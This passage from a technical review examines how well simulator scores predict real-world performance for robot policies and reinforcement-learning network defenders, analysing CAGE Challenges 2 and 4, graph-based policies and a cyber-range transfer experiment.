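Simulator settings that help training don't necessarily make a test more predictive. Kadian and colleagues found that random movement errors made the simulator a worse predictor. But for all three types of sensor, the agent trained with larger random errors did better in the real room than the one trained with errors half the size (0.74 against 0.59 with measured depth, for example). That comparison has only one agent per setting. When Li and colleagues averaged each policy's simulated score over randomly varied backgrounds, lighting and textures, the correlation with real scores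 fell from 0.924 to 0.778. More realism doesn't always help training. In *Rethinking Sim2Real*, which used three walking robots, more detailed physics slowed the simulator, and the policies overfitted to the simulator's remaining errors.

### Newer policies and simulators

SIMPLER's high correlation with real scores did not hold for newer policies. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared five recent policies in three simulators and on a real arm, with 1,115 real runs. SIMPLER's average correlation was 0.402 and its MMRV was 0.128. REALM, the best of the three simulators, had a correlation of 0.785 and an MMRV of 0.030. The tasks and the robot also differed from those used in 2024, so the newer policies may not explain the whole drop. A correlation coefficient therefore describes one combination of simulator, policies and tasks, not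 the simulator alone.

How well a simulator predicts real scores also depends on what changes in the test. In the same study, scores from the simulator VLA-Arena had a correlation of 0.987 with real scores when the researchers reworded the robot's instructions, but only 0.241 when they altered the scene's appearance. Both figures are rough because the study tested only five policies. Even so, someone who had checked this simulator only on reworded instructions would have trusted it far too much on unfamiliar lighting.

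Simulators built from scans of particular places have done better. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turned short videos of six real scenes into simulated ones. The correlation between simulated and real scores averaged 0.9, and the lowest for any scene was 0.81. The researchers first had to train each policy briefly on about 350 simulated demonstrations from other scenes. Without this training the correlation was too low to rank the policies, and too much of it also made the correlation worse. LIBERO, a popular simulated benchmark, was too easy to separate the policies, as Habitat had been. Nearly all of them scored between 90 and 95 per cent on it, although some were good and others poor on the real robot.

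Simulators that generate video with a neural network have improved quickly. Jain and colleagues tried an open one that often invented events when the robot touched an object, and its MMRV was 0.22. By July 2026, *RoboWorld* (2026) reported a correlation of 0.989 between its generated tests and a real-world leaderboard of eight policies.

Some high correlations come from pooling several tasks. *H2RBench* (2026) computes its coefficient over 16 combinations of method and task, and *WorldComposer* (2026) reports 0.91 for four types of policy across three tasks and several levels of difficulty. If every policy succeeds about 90 per cent of the time on one task and 20 per cent on another, both in simulation and in reality, the pooled correlation will be close to 1 even if the simulator orders the policies at random within each task. *H2RBench* also reports an MMRV calculated within tasks, which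 guards against this problem.

Real trials remain the main limit on this evidence. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) checked its ranking against reality on only one task with three policies, because the simulated scenes are so hard to recreate physically. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) steadied its correlations by running 200 simulated starts per policy, but more simulated runs can't reduce the uncertainty in the real scores.

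### Order and level

A simulator can rank agents correctly and still give each one the wrong score. If it scores every policy 20 percentage points too low, the correlation is 1 and the MMRV is 0. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), a simulator for surgical robots, therefore adds a third measure, the mean bias error, which is the average of simulated score minus real score. In SIMPLER's drinks-can task, the six policies averaged 52 per cent in simulation and 64 per cent in reality, a bias of −12 points despite the correlation of 0.976. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) instead found slightly higher scores in simulation than in reality, with a strong correlation between them.

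The order of the scores helps a network's owner choose between agents, and their level helps the owner decide whether to use any of them. The best of ten defenders may still do more damage than no defender. Ranking the do-nothing policy along with the agents would help with the second decision.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) estimates a policy's average real score by combining a few real trials with many simulated ones. Suppose a policy averages 0.60 on 60 real objects and 0.70 on simulated copies of them, so the simulated score is 0.10 too high. If the policy averages 0.66 on 700 more simulated objects, subtracting 0.10 gives a corrected estimate of 0.56. The method also gives a confidence interval, which is valid however poor the simulator is, as long as the objects are random samples from the range of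 interest.

The simulator helps more when it better predicts how one policy's results vary from object to object. Even at a correlation of 0.72, the method saved just over 25 per cent of the real trials needed for an equally narrow interval. It saved just over 20 per cent at 0.59 and nothing at about −0.05.

### What the same test would need on computer networks

No study appears to have published a sim-to-real correlation coefficient for network agents. *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2024) identifies a need for an emulated environment to evaluate transfer to actual networks. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026) studies generalisation by enlarging a network from 16 machines to 61 and varying the attacker, but only in simulation. Nyberg and colleagues scored several defenders on running machines, but on only one network.

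Computing the coefficient would require scoring several agents both in the simulator and on the real network, with the same attacks and scoring rule. Two agents aren't enough, since two points always lie on a straight line. With four agents, the approximate 95 per cent interval around a correlation of 0.9 runs from −0.45 to almost 1, and with twenty it runs from 0.76 to 0.96. Some of the agents should also be similar in quality, or a few very bad ones could produce most of the correlation.

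Testing on one real network would show only whether the simulator ranks agents correctly on that network. With five networks, the experimenter could adjust the simulator to match three and then report the coefficient for the other two, a check that Kadian and colleagues didn't make. Each network should have its own coefficient, because large networks tend to produce larger losses for every agent, and pooling the results would inflate the coefficient. MMRV would also need a common scale, which the experimenter could get by dividing each return by the no-action baseline for that network. Every agent would have to run on all five networks, which rules out policies with fixed inputs and outputs unless the networks have the same layout.

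Such an experiment would be slow but feasible on a cyber range. Testing ten agents on five networks, with ten two-hour episodes for each combination, would take 1,000 hours, or about six weeks running continuously. A high coefficient on the range would support using the simulator to choose agents for range tests, but extending that result to a live network, where nobody scripts the users and attackers, would require separate evidence.

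## Defenders trained on one fixed network: CAGE Challenge 2

A defender trained on one simulated network can fail on another, even in the same simulator. An early demonstration came from CAGE Challenge 2, a 2022 public competition in which all entrants built defenders for the same simulated network. One team then tested its six defenders on altered versions of that network.

### The competition

The organisers of CAGE Challenge 2 belong to TTCP, a defence research partnership between Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to the TTCP CAGE working group's *Call for Submissions* (2022), submissions opened on 1 April and closed on 11 July. Each entrant had to write a defender for a factory's network in the CybORG simulator.

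Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023), who organised the challenge, describe the task in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*. The network has 13 machines in three groups. The first group has five user machines, the second has three enterprise servers and the defender's own machine, and the third has three operational hosts and the operational server, which the factory needs in order to run. The attacker starts each episode in control of one user machine, and the defender can't remove it from that machine. Simulated users also cause false alarms.

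CAGE Challenge 2 has three built-in attackers that follow fixed rules. B-line starts with the network's layout and takes the shortest route to the operational server. Meander has to discover the layout, and tries to compromise every machine in one group before moving to the next. Sleep does nothing, which tests whether a defender leaves a network alone when it isn't under attack.

At each step the defender picks one of 145 actions. It can wait or monitor the whole network, neither of which needs a target. It can also aim any of eleven other actions at any of the 13 machines, which gives 11 × 13 + 2 = 145. These eleven are examining a machine, removing an intruder, restoring the machine to a clean state, and setting up one of eight kinds of decoy service. Removal fails if the intruder has full control of the machine, but restoration still works. The reward at each step is

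−0.1 × (hosts held by the attacker, not counting the first) − (servers held) − (1 if the defender restores a machine) − (10 if the attacker disrupts the operational server)

If the attacker holds two extra hosts and one server during a step in which the defender restores a machine, the reward for that step is −0.2 − 1 − 1 = −2.2. It falls to −12.2 if the attacker also disrupts the operational server.

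The organisers ran every defender against each attacker for 30, 50 and 100 steps, with 1,000 episodes of each combination. The competition score is the sum of the average returns. A perfect score is zero, and taking no action scored −3112.2. Choosing actions at random scored −2015.61, and a simple heuristic that only restores machines scored −823.89. About 165 of the heuristic's lost points came from episodes against Sleep, so it must have restored a machine in roughly nine steps out of ten while nobody was attacking. The organisers' example of a learned defender scored −95.47. TTCP named CardiffUni the winner, with a score of −54.57.

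### What a defender can memorise

In *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning*, Foley, Wang and colleagues (2022) describe the defender's observation as a list of 52 bits, four for each machine. Two of the four bits show whether the attacker has scanned or exploited the machine, and the other two show the attacker's level of access. The position of the bits in the list identifies the machine, so bits 9 to 12, for example, describe the same machine in every episode.

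The list doesn't include a machine's operating system or its connections. A defender trained on one network doesn't need that information, because the machine described by bits 9 to 12 always runs the same software and connects to the same neighbours. The defender can learn by trial and error which kinds of decoy work there. The resulting policy is good for this network, but it depends on every machine staying in its place.

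The defenders could also memorise quirks of the simulator. In *CybORG++*, Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024) found that some intrusions did not reliably trigger the penalty, that the simulator treated one kind of decoy as another, and that certain machines reported a far smaller share of the intrusions on them. They think these bugs probably influenced the defenders' strategies.

The attackers were equally predictable. Foley and colleagues trained one defender only against B-line. Over 100 steps, it lost an average of 12.95 points to B-line but 269.64 to Meander. A defender trained only against Meander did much better on the attacker it hadn't seen, losing 17.71 points to Meander and 24.91 to B-line. Foley and colleagues then added a controller that identified the attacker at the fourth step and switched to the defender trained against it. A one-line rule based on how many machines the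 attacker had scanned by then identified the attacker correctly in all 1,000 episodes. Such a rule can work perfectly because it only has to distinguish two active attackers. Kiely and colleagues found that entries with several specialists and a selector generally did best in the competition.

### Six defenders on three altered networks

Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond CAGE*, tested how much the defenders relied on the fixed network. Their team at Apple had entered six defenders, which took places between second and fourteenth. They trained all six with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm:

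- Tuned PPO is a single policy, trained against a random mixture of B-line and Meander.
- Transfer Learning is a single policy that trained against one attacker and then the other, several times over. The name refers to these changes of attacker, since the network stayed the same.
- TL + Embedding is a variant of Transfer Learning that also learns a compact description of the actions.
- HPPO has one policy that chooses the type of action and another that chooses the machine.
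- Ensemble takes a vote among seven policies.
- Multi-Ensemble takes a vote among five ensembles.

Multi-Ensemble scored best on the original network, at −57.14. For comparison, the team trained a defender that had no false or missed alarms and always knew which attacker it faced. That defender scored −54.73, so Multi-Ensemble had little left to gain on the network it was trained for.

The researchers then built three altered networks. In the first, they swapped the names of four user machines along with their operating systems and services, and changed the order in which the attacker discovers machines. In the second, they swapped two enterprise servers and their software in the same way. In the third, they kept every machine's name and software but gave the attacker more routes. Two of the user machines had originally led to one enterprise server and two to another, but in this network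 all four led to both.

They ran each defender on each altered network without retraining it, for 500 episodes at each length. The table shows the total scores.

| Defender | Original network | User machines swapped | Servers swapped | Paths added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Ensemble | −57.14 | −166.2 | −172.3 | −71.2 |
| Ensemble | −58.62 | −147.2 | −183.6 | −74.1 |
| Transfer Learning | −69.91 | −131.9 | −132.4 | −87.6 |
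| TL + Embedding | −72.26 | −166.2 | −172.5 | −103.5 |
| Tuned PPO | −73.44 | −95.2 | −165.6 | −74.3 |
| HPPO | −120.15 | −176.9 | −255.6 | −117.4 |

On the first altered network, Multi-Ensemble's loss grew by 191 per cent and Tuned PPO's by 30 per cent. Tuned PPO therefore did better than Multi-Ensemble on this network, although Multi-Ensemble had the better competition score.

Multi-Ensemble's total of −166.2 may be a misprint. Its six results add up to −140.9, and −166.2 is also the total for TL + Embedding. If the correct total is −140.9, the loss grew by 147 per cent, and Tuned PPO is still ahead. Ensemble's results on the same network also add up to ten points less than its printed total. The other totals match the sums of their results to within a few tenths of a point.

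The first two altered networks are no harder to defend than the original, since they have the same structure with the names moved around. When Wolk and colleagues reran the restoring heuristic and the do-nothing defender on the altered networks, both scored within a few percentage points of their original results. The researchers didn't train new defenders there because they expected the same scores. The learned defenders' scores therefore dropped mostly because they had memorised details of particular machines.

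The results for each attacker fit this explanation. With the user machines swapped, Multi-Ensemble's average loss over 100 steps rose from 11.5 to 54.5 points against B-line, but only from 19.45 to 27.6 against Meander. Meander takes all the user machines before it moves on, so changing where each one leads affects it less. With the servers swapped, the loss to Meander rose to 45.1. Wolk and colleagues think this was because each decoy works only on certain operating systems, so the defenders were setting up decoys that no longer had any effect.

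This problem may affect one defender more than another with a similar score. Kiely and colleagues found that the winning entry mostly examined machines and removed intruders early, while the runner-up, Multi-Ensemble, relied on decoys. The winner might have coped better with a change of software, but Wolk and colleagues tested only their own defenders.

Tuned PPO did well on the first altered network, but its loss more than doubled on the second. The researchers suggest that its exploration during training may have led it to a policy that happened to suit the first alteration. With only one trained version of Tuned PPO, there is no way to tell whether the good result came from the training method or from luck.

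### How realistic the alterations are

Adding paths did much less harm. Multi-Ensemble's loss grew by about 25 per cent and TL + Embedding's by 43 per cent, the largest increase of the six. Tuned PPO and HPPO scored about the same as before. Almost all of the extra loss came against B-line, which sometimes took one of the new routes. Meander takes every user machine anyway, so the new routes made no difference to it.

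Wolk and colleagues consider this the most realistic of the three changes. They argue that an organisation usually knows what its machines run but may not know every path an attacker could take between them. They therefore expect the move from a simulator to a real network to resemble the third test more than the first two.

That argument depends on accurate records, and the researchers acknowledge that even sophisticated organisations find it hard to keep track of their machines. If somebody replaces a Windows server with a Linux one and doesn't update the simulator, the situation is close to the second test. All three alterations keep the network at 13 machines, and none of these defenders could run with a fourteenth, unlike the policies that accept networks of any size. The milder result is good evidence about unknown paths between known machines, but those paths are a small part of what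 may differ on a real network.

In *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents*, Ondřej, Shin and colleagues (2026) changed even less, altering only the network addresses in a simulator called NetSecGame and keeping the machines, connections and goal the same. The agents that needed training in the simulator trained on five assignments of addresses, and the researchers scored every agent on a sixth. An agent succeeded in an episode if it reached its goal within 100 steps. One agent succeeded in every episode on the five training assignments and in none on the sixth, where choosing actions at random succeeded 6 per cent of the time. Another had almost no generalisation gap but succeeded in only about 52 per cent of episodes on both a familiar assignment and the new one. Across all nine agents, success on the new assignment ranged from 0 to 95 per cent. These scores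 are not directly comparable, because two of the agents could practise on the new assignment first and several relied on models trained elsewhere. The study also tested only one unseen assignment, and its results concern attack rather than defence.

### An unfamiliar attacker

Wolk and colleagues also kept the original network and changed the attacker. Meander normally avoids machines it has already taken, but the new version chooses at random among the machines it knows. It therefore wastes turns on machines it already controls, but sometimes retakes a machine the defender has cleaned. The researchers ran 1,000 episodes of 100 steps with each defender.

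| Defender | Average return against Meander | Average return against the new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | −972.43 | −794.0 |
| Restoring heuristic | −192.62 | −175.22 |
| Multi-Ensemble | −19.45 | −26.83 |
| Ensemble | −19.81 | −26.34 |
| Transfer Learning | −18.24 | −24.68 |
| TL + Embedding | −24.31 | −26.95 |
| Tuned PPO | −22.82 | −37.54 |
| HPPO | −57.89 | −42.08 |

The new attacker is less efficient, since it did less damage to an undefended network. The heuristic also did better against it. But five of the six learned defenders did worse, probably because they had never faced an attacker that came back. Tuned PPO, which had coped best with the swapped user machines, had the largest increase in losses, about 65 per cent. The exception was HPPO, which the researchers suggest had adapted less closely to the original attackers' behaviour.

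The heuristic was less sensitive to the change, but all six learned defenders still lost far fewer points. Replacing them with the heuristic would have made the network much less safe. Wolk and colleagues raise the more worrying possibility that some untested attacker is much more effective against these defenders. They chose their attacker for its simplicity and did not search for the defenders' weaknesses.

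### A fall of 191 per cent, or of 3.5 points

If −166.2 is correct, Multi-Ensemble lost 109 more points on the first altered network than on the original. Wolk and colleagues divide this by the original loss:

(166.2 − 57.14) / 57.14 = 1.91, or 191 per cent

Another way to scale the same result is to ask how much of the damage the defender prevented. Since a perfect defender scores zero, its share of the possible improvement over doing nothing is

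1 − (defender's loss / loss with no action)

For Multi-Ensemble, this share is 1 − 57.14 / 3112.2 = 98.2 per cent on the original network and 1 − 166.2 / 3112.2 = 94.7 per cent on the altered one. Measured this way, the fall is 3.5 percentage points rather than 191 per cent.

The first figure depends heavily on how close to zero the defender started. A defender whose score went from −1 to −3 would have fallen by 200 per cent, even though two unnecessary restores could account for the two points. A poor defender can also look robust on this measure. On the first altered network, HPPO's loss grew by only 47 per cent, the second-smallest increase, yet it had the worst score of the six.

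The second figure has the opposite problem of making any competent defender look nearly perfect. Without a defender, the attacker eventually disrupts the operational server, which carries a penalty of 10 points a step, so the no-action loss is very large. Across all four networks, the six learned defenders range only from 91.8 to 98.2 per cent. But on the altered network, the share of damage that Multi-Ensemble failed to prevent almost tripled, from 1.8 to 5.3 per cent.

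Adding the scores together also gives most of the weight to long episodes. In 30-step episodes against Meander, an undefended network loses only 39.31 points. Multi-Ensemble's share in these episodes is 84 per cent on the original network and 78 per cent with the user machines swapped, well below its overall figures. The restoring heuristic has an overall share of 74 per cent, but in these episodes on the original network it loses 44.29 points, more than an undefended network does.

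Neither figure shows what happened on the network. The extra 43 points that Multi-Ensemble lost to B-line over 100 steps could come from about four steps of disruption to the operational server or from 43 unnecessary restores, a difference that would matter a great deal to a factory's owner. Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, analysed two other entries from the competition by tracking important events within each episode, which makes such differences visible. The same problem arises in a later CAGE challenge. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, found that restoring machines accounted for 41 per cent of one leading defender's loss there, through a penalty missing from the published reward tables.

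These calculations use the original network's do-nothing score, −3112.2, as the baseline, though strictly the altered network needs its own. Wolk and colleagues report that the do-nothing score on the altered network was within a few percentage points of the original, but they don't give the number. If it was 5 per cent higher or lower, Multi-Ensemble's share would be between 94.4 and 94.9 per cent, so the error is small in this case.

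The choice of baseline matters more with the unfamiliar attacker, for which the researchers did publish a new no-action score. Multi-Ensemble achieved 98.0 per cent of the possible improvement against the original Meander. Against the new attacker, it achieved 97.2 per cent with the old baseline but 96.6 per cent with the new, correct one, so the old baseline understates the fall by almost half. The heuristic lost fewer points to the new attacker than to Meander because the new attacker was weaker, but with the correct baseline its share of the possible improvement fell from 80.2 to 77.9 per cent.

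## Defenders built for networks of varying size: CAGE Challenge 4 and graph-based policies

None of the six defenders that Wolk and colleagues tested could have run on the CAGE Challenge 2 network with even one more machine. Real networks gain and lose machines all the time, so several groups have built policies that accept networks of any size. Some of these policies defend unfamiliar networks well, but others run on them and defend them little better than an ordinary policy would.

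### Why an ordinary policy fits only one network

An ordinary policy network has a separate set of weights for each number in the observation and one output for each action, so the policy for the office with three machines can't handle a fourth. Dudman and Bull (2025) point out in *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* that a large computer network also has so many possible actions that training takes longer and a good policy is harder to find.

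Developers can get around the size limit by padding, which means reserving spare inputs and outputs and filling the unused inputs with zeros. But the weights are still tied to positions in the list, so the policy would treat a laptop in the database's old position as a database. Symes Thompson, Mavroudis and colleagues (2024), in *Entity-based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, expect padding to work poorly for this reason.

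### One formula for every machine

The alternative is to apply the same formula to every machine. An entity-based policy receives the network as a list of things, each with its own features, and a graph-based policy also receives the connections between them. Suppose that in the small office the workstation connects to the web server, which connects to the database. A very simple graph-based policy could give each machine a restore score of

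4 × (1 if the machine has an alert) + 2 × (share of its neighbours with alerts) − 3

The policy gives waiting a score of 0 and picks the action with the highest score. If only the workstation has an alert, the scores are 1 for the workstation, −2 for the web server and −3 for the database, so the policy restores the workstation. If somebody then connects a laptop to the web server, the formula gives the laptop −3. The web server's score drops to −2.33, because only one of its three neighbours now has an alert. The policy still restores the workstation, and nobody had to add a weight. The order of the machines in the list makes no difference.

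A graph neural network does this with a list of learned numbers for each machine instead of a single score. Each layer updates a machine's list using its neighbours' lists, so two layers carry information across two connections. A Transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, combines each machine's list with those of all the others and learns how much weight to give each one.

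The way a policy chooses actions, like the way it reads the network, must not depend on the order in which the machines are listed. King, Bowman and Huang (2025), in *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained three graph-based policies on the CAGE Challenge 2 network. One of them joined the machines' descriptions into a single list, in a fixed order, before choosing an action. It scored best on the original network, at −57.30, but when the researchers shuffled the order of all the machines, its score fell to −1950.72, about the same as acting at random. The other two score each machine separately, and their results changed by less than 2 per cent.

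### New networks from the same generator

Symes Thompson and colleagues tested a Transformer policy in Yawning Titan, a simple simulator in which each machine has a vulnerability score and is either compromised or not. The defender sees both facts for every machine. At each step it can restore one machine or make one less vulnerable. The attacker enters at a random machine and spreads along the connections. The defender's reward at each step is the share of machines that aren't compromised, so a perfect score over a 100-step episode is 100.

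The researchers trained policies on networks of 10, 20 or 40 machines, generating a new random network for every episode. They then tested one policy from each training size on 1,000 new networks of each size, without further training. The table gives the mean scores.

| Machines in training | Tested on 10 machines | Tested on 20 machines | Tested on 40 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.84 | 96.28 | 97.59 |
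| 20 | 93.76 | 96.23 | 95.50 |
| 40 | 92.85 | 96.25 | 97.60 |

The test networks were new, and in six of the nine combinations their size was new too. But the same program generated the training and test networks, with the same probability of a connection between any two machines, and the attacker never changed. An ordinary PPO policy couldn't be tested on networks of other sizes. It learned well on a single fixed network but struggled when the network changed every episode.

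The average scores are all close to 100, so a small difference between them can reflect a large relative difference in how many machines the attacker held. On networks of 40 machines, the policy trained on 20 scored 95.50 and the policy trained on 40 scored 97.60. This means the attacker held an average of 4.5 per cent of the machines against the first policy and 2.4 per cent against the second, nearly a twofold difference. The policy trained on 40 machines also scored only 16.1 in at least one episode on a network of 10. Its mean score and its standard deviation of 7.65 on that test are consistent with about ten such episodes in 1,000. However, the paper's text gives a standard deviation of 0.87 for what seems to be the same test, so one of the two figures is probably wrong.

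Yawning Titan also makes a change of topology fairly easy to handle. The policy's input leaves out the connections between machines, so it doesn't have to interpret new ones, and the input always shows which machines the attacker holds. At each step, the attacker tries to take one machine and the defender can restore one. A rule that restores any compromised machine might do nearly as well, though the experiments didn't include one. Symes Thompson and colleagues say the result needs checking in more complex simulators and on other types of topology.

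### More users on the same network

In *An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence*, Sandoval, Mavroudis and colleagues (2025) used the more detailed network from CAGE Challenge 2. Their policy is a graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. It receives each machine's group, its number of open ports and whether it holds malicious files, along with the number of open connections between machines. They trained it on the standard network against the Meander attacker, in episodes of 30 steps, then tested it on versions it had not trained on, with user machines added or removed. All of these versions still had the same three groups of machines and the same structure between them.

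The researchers also trained a new policy on each altered network for comparison. A larger network may be harder for any defender, so a lower score there doesn't necessarily mean a policy transferred badly. The transferred policy's median score was close to the locally trained policy's on each network, but its worst episodes were sometimes considerably worse, especially on the networks that differed most from the original. The lowest scores come from episodes in which the attacker disrupts the operational server, so a comparison of medians leaves out the failures that would matter most to the network's owner.

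The simulator also produced connections that were missing from its configuration file. The policy kept running when they appeared, which an ordinary policy with no graph input cannot demonstrate. Sandoval and colleagues leave open how many unexpected connections the policy could handle.

### Running on a network without defending it well

A policy accepts a new network if it can read the observation and choose a valid action. A developer can check this from the policy's design before training. Good performance depends on what the policy has learned, so someone has to measure it by testing the trained policy.

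In their own version of the Yawning Titan test, King and colleagues trained each policy on one random network, then ran it for ten episodes on each of 50 new networks of the same size. A perfect score on their scale is 1, so their scores are not directly comparable with those of Symes Thompson and colleagues, who used a different scale.

| Policy | 10 machines | 20 machines | 40 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
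| Ordinary policy with fixed inputs | 0.251 | 0.231 | 0.168 |
| Earlier graph design, adapted from other work | 0.738 | −0.039 | −0.030 |
| King and colleagues' simpler graph policy | 0.268 | 0.544 | 0.931 |
| King and colleagues' graph policy with attention | 0.817 | 0.563 | 0.996 |

All three graph policies in the table accept networks of any size, but the earlier design scored below the ordinary policy on networks of 20 and 40 machines. It had done about as well as the newer designs during training. On 10 machines, the simpler graph policy was hardly better than the ordinary one.

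King and colleagues suggest that the earlier design may have failed because its learning algorithm explored too little, or because it summarises the network by adding up the machines' descriptions. A sum grows with the number of machines. Suppose a policy adds 0.2 to the score for waiting for each machine on the network, and gives restoring a compromised server a score of 3. With 13 machines, waiting scores 2.6 and the policy restores the server. With 21 machines, waiting scores 4.2 and the policy leaves the server compromised. The policy runs without an error on both networks. King and colleagues use an average or a maximum instead of a sum.

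Even so, both of their policies struggled when eight more machines filled the user group of the CAGE Challenge 2 network. Adding or removing a single machine usually made little difference, but removing an enterprise server hurt the simpler policy, which scores each machine from its near neighbours alone and rarely defended the user machines at all. The policy with attention also uses a summary of the whole network, and it coped better with the missing server. In Yawning Titan, however, its performance fell faster than the simpler policy's on networks much larger than those it had trained on. The policy that copes better with small changes to its training network may therefore not be the better one for a much larger network.

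### CAGE Challenge 4

CAGE Challenge 4 made varying network size part of a public competition. Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, say it was meant to test teams of learning agents on an enterprise network. In TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4*, released in February 2024, five defenders protect a military base. Four defend one zone each, and the fifth defends the three headquarters zones. A contractor's zone has no defender, and the attacker always keeps a foothold there.

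Each zone has one to six servers and three to ten user machines, drawn at random, for a total of 4 to 16 machines. The arrangement of the zones stays the same. The defenders lose points when users can't work or reach a service, when users access a compromised service, and when the attacker disrupts a machine. The largest penalties, of 10 points each, apply in one of the two operational zones while its mission is active. Actions take time, and a restore takes five steps. The organisers score each team of defenders on 100 random episodes of 500 steps, all against the same scripted attacker.

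An ordinary policy can still run here because the standard observation reserves 16 slots per zone and fills the empty ones with zeros, but this doesn't ensure that it performs well. King and colleagues' attention-based policy finished fifth, the highest place for an entry that didn't rely on hand-written rules. They report that the organisers' review found the other learned teams' main weakness was their inability to adapt to the random networks.

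### One agent for five segments

Dudman and Bull built their defender, TERLA, for this challenge. The name stands for Topological Extensions for Reinforcement Learning Agents, and the extensions fit around an ordinary PPO policy. First, TERLA turns the observation into a graph. A graph neural network then compresses the graph into a list of 70 numbers, whatever the size of the network. From these, the PPO policy picks one of five actions:

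- do nothing
- check the least compromised machine for malware
- remove the intruder from the most compromised machine
- restore the most compromised machine
- set up a decoy on the most compromised machine

Finally, a hand-written rule picks the most compromised machine. Machines with alerts for both a malicious process and a malicious connection rank highest, followed by those with only a process alert, then those with only a connection alert. If two machines tie, the rule takes the first in the list. The five actions therefore work on a network of any size, but the policy can't choose between machines with the same alerts or block traffic between zones.

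Dudman and Bull trained TERLA either as five separate agents, one for each segment, or as a single agent that trained in all five segments and was then copied to defend them. Training lasted about a million steps, or 2,000 episodes. The agents received no new observations while an action was in progress, and each learned from a simplified reward for its own segment. The final scores used the competition's rewards over 100 episodes of 500 steps each.

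| Defender | Mean return | Standard deviation | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | −6650 | 1420 | 0% |
| PPO with TERLA's waiting and rewards | −6300 | 940 | 5% |
| Random actions | −5150 | 1049 | 23% |
| Ordinary PPO | −2825 | 912 | 58% |
| TERLA, five separate agents | −2773 | 917 | 58% |
| TERLA, one shared agent | −2048 | 799 | 69% |

Effectiveness is the share of the no-action loss that the defender prevented. It is 69 per cent for the shared agent (1 − 2048 / 6650) and 58 per cent for ordinary PPO (1 − 2825 / 6650). The shared agent lost 777 points fewer than ordinary PPO. That difference is more than six times its standard error, so luck in the 100 episodes does not plausibly explain it. The five separate agents lost only 52 points fewer than ordinary PPO, which could easily be chance.

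### What the 69 per cent supports

The shared agent trained in the same five segments that it later defended. The number of machines changed from episode to episode, so many of the exact layouts in the final test were probably new to it, but they came from the same generator as the training layouts. The result shows that one policy can defend segments of several sizes, including a headquarters with three zones, but not how well it would defend a segment it had never trained in. Dudman and Bull could have tested this by training the agent on the four single-zone segments and scoring it on the headquarters.

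The shared agent may outperform the separate ones because it had more experience. It learned from all five segments at once and settled on a policy after about 300,000 steps, while some of the separate agents needed the full million. If so, using a design that fits every segment improves training, but the shared agent's lead is not evidence of transfer.

It is also unclear how much the graph contributed. Ordinary PPO did very badly with TERLA's waiting and simplified rewards, so those two techniques alone don't explain the improvement. Dudman and Bull think this version failed because it lacked TERLA's rule for choosing machines. They didn't include an ordinary policy with that rule and the five actions but no graph, which would have separated the graph's effect from the rule's.

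Waiting may still have helped TERLA's final score. Rice and colleagues found that the simulator ignores a new command to a defender that is still busy, but deducts one point if the command was to restore a machine. Two other defenders scored about 100 and 146 points lower per episode when the checks that prevent this were switched off. Ordinary PPO had no such check, so some of its 777-point deficit may come from penalties for restores that never happened.

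### Stronger defenders in the same challenge

Ordinary PPO's score of −2825 is a weak baseline. *ACDZero* (2026), which adds planning to a graph-based policy, reports −597.28 for its own version of PPO and −150.03 for the full system. When Rice and colleagues reran the defender that King and colleagues had entered, it scored −191.34. Measured against Rice and colleagues' no-action score of −6592.68, that defender is 97 per cent effective and the PPO baseline in *ACDZero* is 91 per cent effective. Dudman and Bull acknowledge that the best competition entries outscored ordinary PPO. They note that those entries were built specifically to win and used hand-written rules or tracked observations and actions across the team of agents.

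Longer training doesn't seem to account for the whole difference. Rice and colleagues trained King and colleagues' defender from scratch four times. After 2,000 episodes, about as many as TERLA had, the four versions averaged −457.8. The scoring method may account for some of the gap, since Dudman and Bull scored their agents with no random choice among actions. When Rice and colleagues made King and colleagues' finished defender always take its most probable action, its loss almost tripled, to 552.22 points, which is still far less than TERLA lost.

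Rice and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes closer to a held-out test. They trained one copy of King and colleagues' defender on a single layout and another on changing layouts, then scored both on 100 episodes with random layouts. The first scored −387.12 and the second −316.72, which correspond to 94 and 95 per cent effectiveness. A graph-based policy trained on one layout defended many others fairly well, although the zones and the attacker stayed the same. The benefit of training on varied layouts is less clear, because the researchers ran each kind of training only once and the single-layout copy had scored higher at all four earlier checkpoints they compared.

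All of these scores come from simulators. Dudman and Bull recommend testing TERLA next on an emulated network with a real intrusion detection system, where it would advise human operators instead of acting alone. Nyberg and colleagues have tested a related type of policy on virtual machines.

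## From simulator to running machines: the Swedish cyber range experiment

Nyberg and colleagues trained graph-based policies in a simulator. Without retraining them, they then had the policies defend a network of 37 virtual machines on the Swedish Defence Research Agency's cyber range. They ran 134 two-hour episodes, about 30 for each of four defenders, and asked five people to try the same task. Training on the range would have been impractical because the policies learned from 2 million steps, which would take almost two years at one defender action every 30 seconds.

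### The network, the attacker and the defenders

The network belongs to a fictional organisation that keeps maintenance records, buys spare parts and stores salaries. It has 16 office computers, about a dozen servers and a separate group of monitoring machines that neither side can act on. Simulated users work at the office computers. A simulated administrator sometimes connects to other machines and runs commands on them, which can look a lot like an intrusion.

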